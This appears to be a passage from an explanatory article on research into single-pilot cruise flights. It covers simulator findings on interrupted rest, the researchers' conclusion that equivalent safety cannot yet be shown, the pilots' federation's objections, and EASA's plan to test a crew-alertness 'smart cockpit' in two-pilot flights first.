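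The simulator results were less alarming. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operation, and grogginess had no measurable effect on their performance. But few pilots took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after one of them had been asleep. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot who was alone at the controls made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

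Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that the proposed arrangement is less safe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the planned systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The present arrangement isn't perfect either, since a pilot may already fly alone for up to 45 minutes while the other takes a short rest. But the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the change, and they could not meet it without evidence, even if their claim was true.

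IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, saying that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, and the study does not establish a claim that general. EASA has left the question open. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove its benefits in normal two-pilot flights first.

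Introducing the new system in two-pilot cockpits first is prudent, because the second pilot can catch its mistakes. Records from those flights can show how often an alertness monitor raises a false alarm, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone with it. The manufacturers will need separate evidence about that before they remove the second pilot.
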